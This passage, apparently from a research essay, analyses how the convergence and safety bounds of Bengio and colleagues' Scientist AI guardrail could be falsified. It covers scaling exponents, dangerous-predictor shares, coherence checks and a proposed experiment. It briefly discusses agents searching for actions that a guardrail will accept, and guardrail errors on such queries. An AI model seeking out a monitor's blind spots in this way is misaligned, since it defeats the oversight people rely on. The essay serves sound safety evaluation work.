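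The geometric argument in another appendix has a similar weakness. In its simplest case, all predictors in a band are equally far from the posterior, and their errors point in random directions. Suppose there are 10,000 independent directions, 100 of which matter for the harm, and a predictor is dangerous if those 100 account for at least 10% of its squared error. On average they account for 1%, and at most about 10^−314 of the predictors are dangerous. With only 100 independent directions, one of which matters, the same formula gives a bound of about 0.0007. A neural network uses the same weights for all its answers, so it may have far fewer independent directions of error than it has queries. The paper includes the caveat that the bound can collapse if the dangerous errors lie in directions that the loss hardly penalises.

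Both numbers are also hard to check. Randomly initialised networks almost never have a low loss, so sampling them reveals little about the bands that a trained predictor would reach. C_bad can also be finite but too large to be useful. If one predictor in a trillion is dangerous and training multiplies that share by a trillion, the bound is 1. Bengio and colleagues say that neither number can be computed directly in practice, and they describe the claim that R_shell is small as a conjecture not yet established for specific scenarios.

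They suggest that readers who doubt the condition on training can rely on the limit argument instead, which needs convergence but not that condition. Both arguments still require the exact posterior to be an adequate guardrail. If it isn't, predictors very close to the posterior will generally be dangerous too, and R_shell will be close to 1.

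## What observations would falsify the claim

In the 2026 Scientist AI paper, Bengio and colleagues assume that the error goes to zero as training continues. This means that for any tolerance, there is some amount of compute beyond which the error stays below it. No finite experiment can refute this assumption, because it doesn't specify that amount. If a network trained with 10^20 operations is still wrong by 0.1, the necessary amount may be 10^22, and if it is still wrong at 10^22, 10^30. An experiment can't confirm the assumption either, because an error that has been falling may level off later.

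Three more specific claims are open to refutation, each by a different kind of evidence.

One counterexample, however artificial, is enough to falsify a theorem about a fully specified method. For example, a GFlowNet's probabilities stayed wrong by 0.4 on an eight-node graph, which refutes the claim that every GFlowNet can learn every distribution over graphs. The Scientist AI design isn't specific enough to test this way, because nobody has yet written its training objective as a formula.

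**A practical claim** is that the error falls at a useful rate on the queries that matter. Measurements can count against this claim if its supporters specify the rate and the queries beforehand.

If the claim is that the system's probabilities are true of the world, outcomes can falsify it. Suppose a system gives each of 1,000 independent events a probability of 1%, and 50 of them happen. The expected number is 10, with a standard deviation of about 3, so the system is clearly wrong about the world. The network may still have matched its target posterior if the posterior itself was mistaken, but then convergence gives users no assurance about the events they care about. Testing against outcomes is also slow for rare harms, because an observer needs about three million comparable cases without a harm to be 95% confident that it happens less than once in a million cases.

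The rest of this section is mostly about the practical claim.

### What counts as a useful rate

Suppose the error is proportional to compute to the power −0.1. Reducing the error tenfold then takes 10^10 times as much compute, because (10^10)^0.1 = 10. If the compute available for training grew fourfold every year, that increase would take almost 17 years.

| Error is proportional to compute to the power | Compute needed to halve the error | Compute needed to cut it to a tenth |
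|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times | 10 times |
| −0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |
| −0.05 | About a million times | 10^20 times |

The error converges to zero in every row. Reducing a guardrail's error bound from 5 percentage points to 0.5 would be feasible in the top rows but not in the bottom ones.

The measure of error also matters, because the earlier bound on errors in probability is proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. If the divergence falls with an exponent of 0.1, the bound falls with an exponent of only 0.05.

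Slow convergence is hard to distinguish from no convergence. On the problem with hidden tables, four times as much training lowered a two-layer network's gap only from 0.105 to 0.091 bits, which Feder and Urbanke interpret as a floor set by the network's capacity. But the same two numbers also fit a power law with an exponent of 0.10 and no floor. A further sixteenfold increase in training would distinguish the two explanations. The gap would fall to about 0.068 bits under the power law, but only to about 0.087 bits if there is a floor and the part of the gap above it shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of sequences.

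Feder and Urbanke also give a reason to expect much faster convergence. They treat a randomly initialised architecture as a prior over predictors, and measure the complexity of a target by how little of the prior's probability lies close to it. If the network can represent the exact answer, the gap should be roughly this complexity divided by the amount of training data, which gives an exponent of 1. Their eight-layer networks improved at about that rate over a single doubling of training length. They say measuring the exponent properly would require several training lengths for each architecture.

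### Observations that would count against the practical claim

Researchers can make numerical predictions in advance, as Feder and Urbanke did for sequences made from two independent chains. Partway through a sequence, they replaced the transition probabilities of one chain or both without signaling the change to the network. Replacing one chain's probabilities added 0.173 bits to the loss after 1,024 symbols. Exact inference therefore implies an increase of about 0.345 bits when both are replaced, and the trained network's loss rose by 0.350 bits. Any predictor that treats the two chains separately and alike would show the same doubling, so this result alone is weak evidence of Bayesian inference.

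A sharper test used symbols that had just appeared for the first time. In one problem, all symbols share the same unknown base frequencies for what comes next, so exact inference can use what followed the other symbols. In one setting, exact inference beat a uniform guess by 0.799 bits, and the network beat it by 0.793. In a control problem where the other symbols carry no such information, the network's advantage was less than 0.0005 bits. A network that had learned to copy common symbols in general would have failed the control.

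The thresholds below are similar. A twofold fall in error over a thousandfold increase in compute corresponds to an exponent of 0.1. Other thresholds would be defensible, as long as nobody changes them after seeing the results. A network whose error is already small enough for its intended use does not have to improve further.

| Observation | Measurement | Counts against the claim if |
|---|---|---|
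| Error levels off on solvable problems | Average KL divergence from the exact posterior, as network size, training steps and examples all grow | It falls less than twofold over a thousandfold increase in compute |
| Rare or searched-for queries do not improve | Average error on a fixed list of rare queries, and the largest error that a search of fixed length finds | Either falls less than twofold while the average KL divergence falls a hundredfold |
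| Independent runs share an error | The part of the squared error that remains after averaging the runs | It makes up over 90% of the total and falls less than twofold over a thousandfold increase in compute |
| Answers remain incoherent | Average violation of a fixed list of probability rules | It falls less than twofold over a thousandfold increase in compute |

#### Error that levels off

Network size, training steps and the number of examples have to grow together, because a shortage of any one can produce a plateau. On Feder and Urbanke's problem with shared base frequencies, four times as much training changed a four-layer network's gap by less than 0.0002 bits in one test, while the eight-layer networks' gap was still falling.

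If the error still levels off after everything has been scaled up, a supporter of the claim can blame the training recipe. This is often reasonable, since two runs of the same four-layer design ended with very different gaps on the hidden tables. The explanation deserves credit if the supporter names the fault and correctly predicts what will happen without it. But if the plateau is the only evidence of a fault, "enough training" just means training that reaches the right answer, and the claim is true by definition.

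#### Queries that are rare or that a search selects

A hundredfold fall in the average KL divergence should reduce a typical error in probability about tenfold. If the largest error that a search can find barely shrinks, the improvement does not extend to the queries that a determined user would ask.

Supporters claim convergence only over the deployment distribution, which Bengio and colleagues define by whatever process selects the queries at run time. For a system that receives ordinary questions, supporters can fairly set aside failures on queries outside that distribution. When an agent looks for actions that a guardrail will accept, however, its search is part of the process, so the claim covers the queries it produces. Supporters may exclude such queries in advance, but the claim then no longer covers this use of the guardrail. If they could exclude queries after the network had failed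 on them, no result could falsify the claim.

#### Runs that agree on a wrong answer

For several runs with outputs q₁, q₂ and so on, and an exact answer p, the average squared error splits into two parts:

average of (qᵢ − p)² = (mean output − p)² + variance of the outputs

If the true probability p is 0.5 and five runs output 0.39, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.41, the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.00004. Comparing the runs only with each other would miss 99.6% of the mean squared error.

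Agarwal and colleagues ran the LSTM five times on the hidden Markov problem, and its entropy error averaged 0.411 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.003 between runs. The small spread rules out one unlucky run as the explanation for the error, though it doesn't prove that the runs gave the same wrong answers. A supporter of the claim can reasonably reply that a different architecture would do better, since Mamba's error on the same problem was far smaller.

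Each new architecture that settles on the same wrong answer makes it less plausible that too little training caused the error. If supporters treat agreement between architectures as evidence of accuracy and disagreement as a sign of too little training, the claim can't be falsified, because either result would count in its favour.

#### Incoherence that persists

The other three observations require exact answers, but incoherence can reveal errors even in a system that answers questions in ordinary language. The weighted-average rule from the disease test holds for any statements A and B:

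P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not-B) × P(not-B)

The law of total probability requires that P(A) = P(A|B)P(B) + P(A|not-B)(1 − P(B)). Suppose the network's estimates of these four probabilities are each within δ of the exact value. Errors in the two conditional probabilities change the right side by at most δ, because it is a weighted average of them. An error in P(B) shifts the weights, which changes the right side by at most another δ. The left side can also be off by δ, so the two sides differ by at most 3δ. If they differ by D, at least one estimate must be off by at least D/3.

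In the earlier contaminated medicine example, the network's direct estimate of harm was 0.4% and its estimate by cases was 0.9%. Whatever the true posterior is, one or more of the network's four answers must be wrong by at least about 0.17 percentage points.

Bengio and colleagues accept that their predictor will never represent a fully consistent distribution, so the claim requires only that incoherence shrink. Supporters could object that testing the network's immediate answers is unfair, since the design improves those answers by averaging over explanations. Testing the final answers meets that objection. Supporters could also say that two sentences in ordinary language rarely mean exactly the same thing, so people who haven't seen the outputs should decide which sentences are equivalent. If supporters could instead reinterpret each failing pair until its meanings differed, no result could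 count against the claim.

Training directly on these rules would also weaken the test, because a network can become coherent without becoming accurate, like the one that always answers 0.01.

### The tests in the Scientist AI paper

Bengio and colleagues propose tests for two parts of their argument. One group concerns language. They want to know whether the predictor distinguishes the truth of a claim from the fact that someone made it, and whether it understands statements as intended. They suggest

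- minimal pairs, such as "the Earth constantly accelerates upwards" and "the Flat Earth Society said that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards"
- paraphrases and translations, which should receive the same probability
- contradictions and entailments, which should receive compatible probabilities
- factual questions in fields where the training data contain mostly reports of what people said.

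These tests would detect a predictor that had reverted to imitating people. Such a predictor would give high probabilities to popular claims that measurements have refuted, so those claims are the best material for minimal pairs. The tests can also set a lower limit on the error. If two equivalent sentences receive 2% and 10%, at least one answer is wrong by 4 percentage points or more. The same holds if one statement receives a probability 8 points higher than another statement that it entails.

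The tests would not catch an error that is consistent across wordings. In the earlier example of a toxic chemical, a predictor that has missed the relevant theory answers 1% when the posterior is 18.8%, and it could give the same answer in English, French and every paraphrase. The paper sets no threshold for failure, and it presents the tests as checks on its assumptions about language, not on convergence.

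The other proposal concerns R_shell, the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised networks with similar losses. Researchers would sample many initialisations and training runs, then search narrow bands of loss for dangerous predictors. Finding many in one band would refute the claim that R_shell is small. Bengio and colleagues suggest stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics as a possible probe, which adds noise to gradient descent so that it keeps moving among low-loss networks instead of settling on one. They acknowledge that such probes "can refute" a small value but can't certify it.

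If 3,000 networks drawn at random from a band include no dangerous one, researchers can be 95% confident only that the share of dangerous networks is below 0.1%. The argument may hold only if the share is as low as one in a trillion. Finding one dangerous network in that random sample would be strong evidence against a share that small. Finding one through a targeted search would prove that such networks exist, but it wouldn't measure how common they are.

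If 5% of training runs produced dangerous predictors, the product of R_shell and C_bad (the factor by which training increases the share of dangerous predictors) would have to be about 0.05 or more. This result would refute the hoped-for bound but would not show which of the two numbers was too large. An appendix suggests a way to investigate C_bad separately. Among networks with similar losses, researchers would check whether gradients, curvature or other quantities that influence training can predict which networks belong to a stand-in for the dangerous group, such as those that underestimate a particular set of hazards. If they can, training could favour the dangerous group by accident.

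Both proposals for R_shell and C_bad depend on recognising a dangerous predictor. The paper's definition of such a predictor uses the exact posterior to calculate harm, which nobody can do for the real system. The tests are therefore feasible only in small artificial worlds or with a substitute definition.

Neither group of tests addresses the convergence assumption, but a definition in the paper could make it testable. For a fixed amount of training, a predictor is cautious at levels ρ and ε if at most a share ε of queries are failures of epistemic caution at level ρ. Suppose developers announced that a predictor would meet this standard with ρ = 2% and ε = 0.1%. They should then see at most about ten failures on 10,000 random deployment queries with known posteriors. If the predictor met the standard, more than 20 failures would occur in fewer than one in 500 such tests, so seeing that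 many would refute the announcement.

### An experiment at today's scale

Feder and Urbanke's problem with hidden tables is a good basis for a decisive test, because it is hard for a network and still has an exact answer. The number of tables that exact inference has to average over depends on how many values the hidden pairs can take:

| Possible hidden values | Symbols | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 8 | 840 |
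| 2 and 6 | 12 | 332,640 |
| 2 and 8 | 16 | 259,459,200 |

Their largest networks took about 4 × 10^18 operations to train, by the common estimate of six operations per weight per symbol. A thousand times as many operations would be enough to train a network with about 30 times as many weights on about 30 times as many sequences. One such run would take about 116 days on a processor that performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, or roughly two days on 64 of them. Many research groups could afford five runs at that level and five at each of three lower levels, each with a tenth of the operations of the level above.

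Before the large runs, the researchers would use small ones to choose the learning rate and the division of compute between network size and number of examples, and would publish these choices, the test queries and the search method. The most informative measurement is after 256 symbols, where the eight-layer gap was still at least 0.022 bits. An eightfold fall, to about 0.003 bits, would correspond to an exponent of 0.3 and support the practical claim. A gap still above 0.012 bits would count against it, and anything in between would be inconclusive.

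For each network, a search would start from ordinary sequences and change one symbol at a time to increase the difference between the network's answer and the exact one. Every sequence has a positive probability in this model, so an exact answer always exists. The search needs many exact answers, so it would run mostly on the two smaller problems, where each takes little computation. Comparing the five runs would also show how much of the remaining error they share.

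Researchers would measure how much compute a network needs on each of the three problems to bring the gap below 0.01 bits. The number of tables grows about 400-fold from the smallest problem to the middle one, and 780-fold from there to the largest. If the compute grows about as fast as the number of tables, the network has learned no real shortcut, and this method won't make inference over all possible scientific theories feasible. If the compute grows only about as fast as the number of symbols, that would be the best evidence so far that learned inference can avoid the full sum.

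In a further stage, researchers could write the same sequences and questions as English statements, with paraphrases, and fine-tune language models of several sizes to answer them. The exact probabilities would stay the same, so a predictor that gave the same wrong answer to every paraphrase would fail. Bengio and colleagues do not want to start their predictor from an existing language model, but they say experiments with one could provide evidence about their approach.
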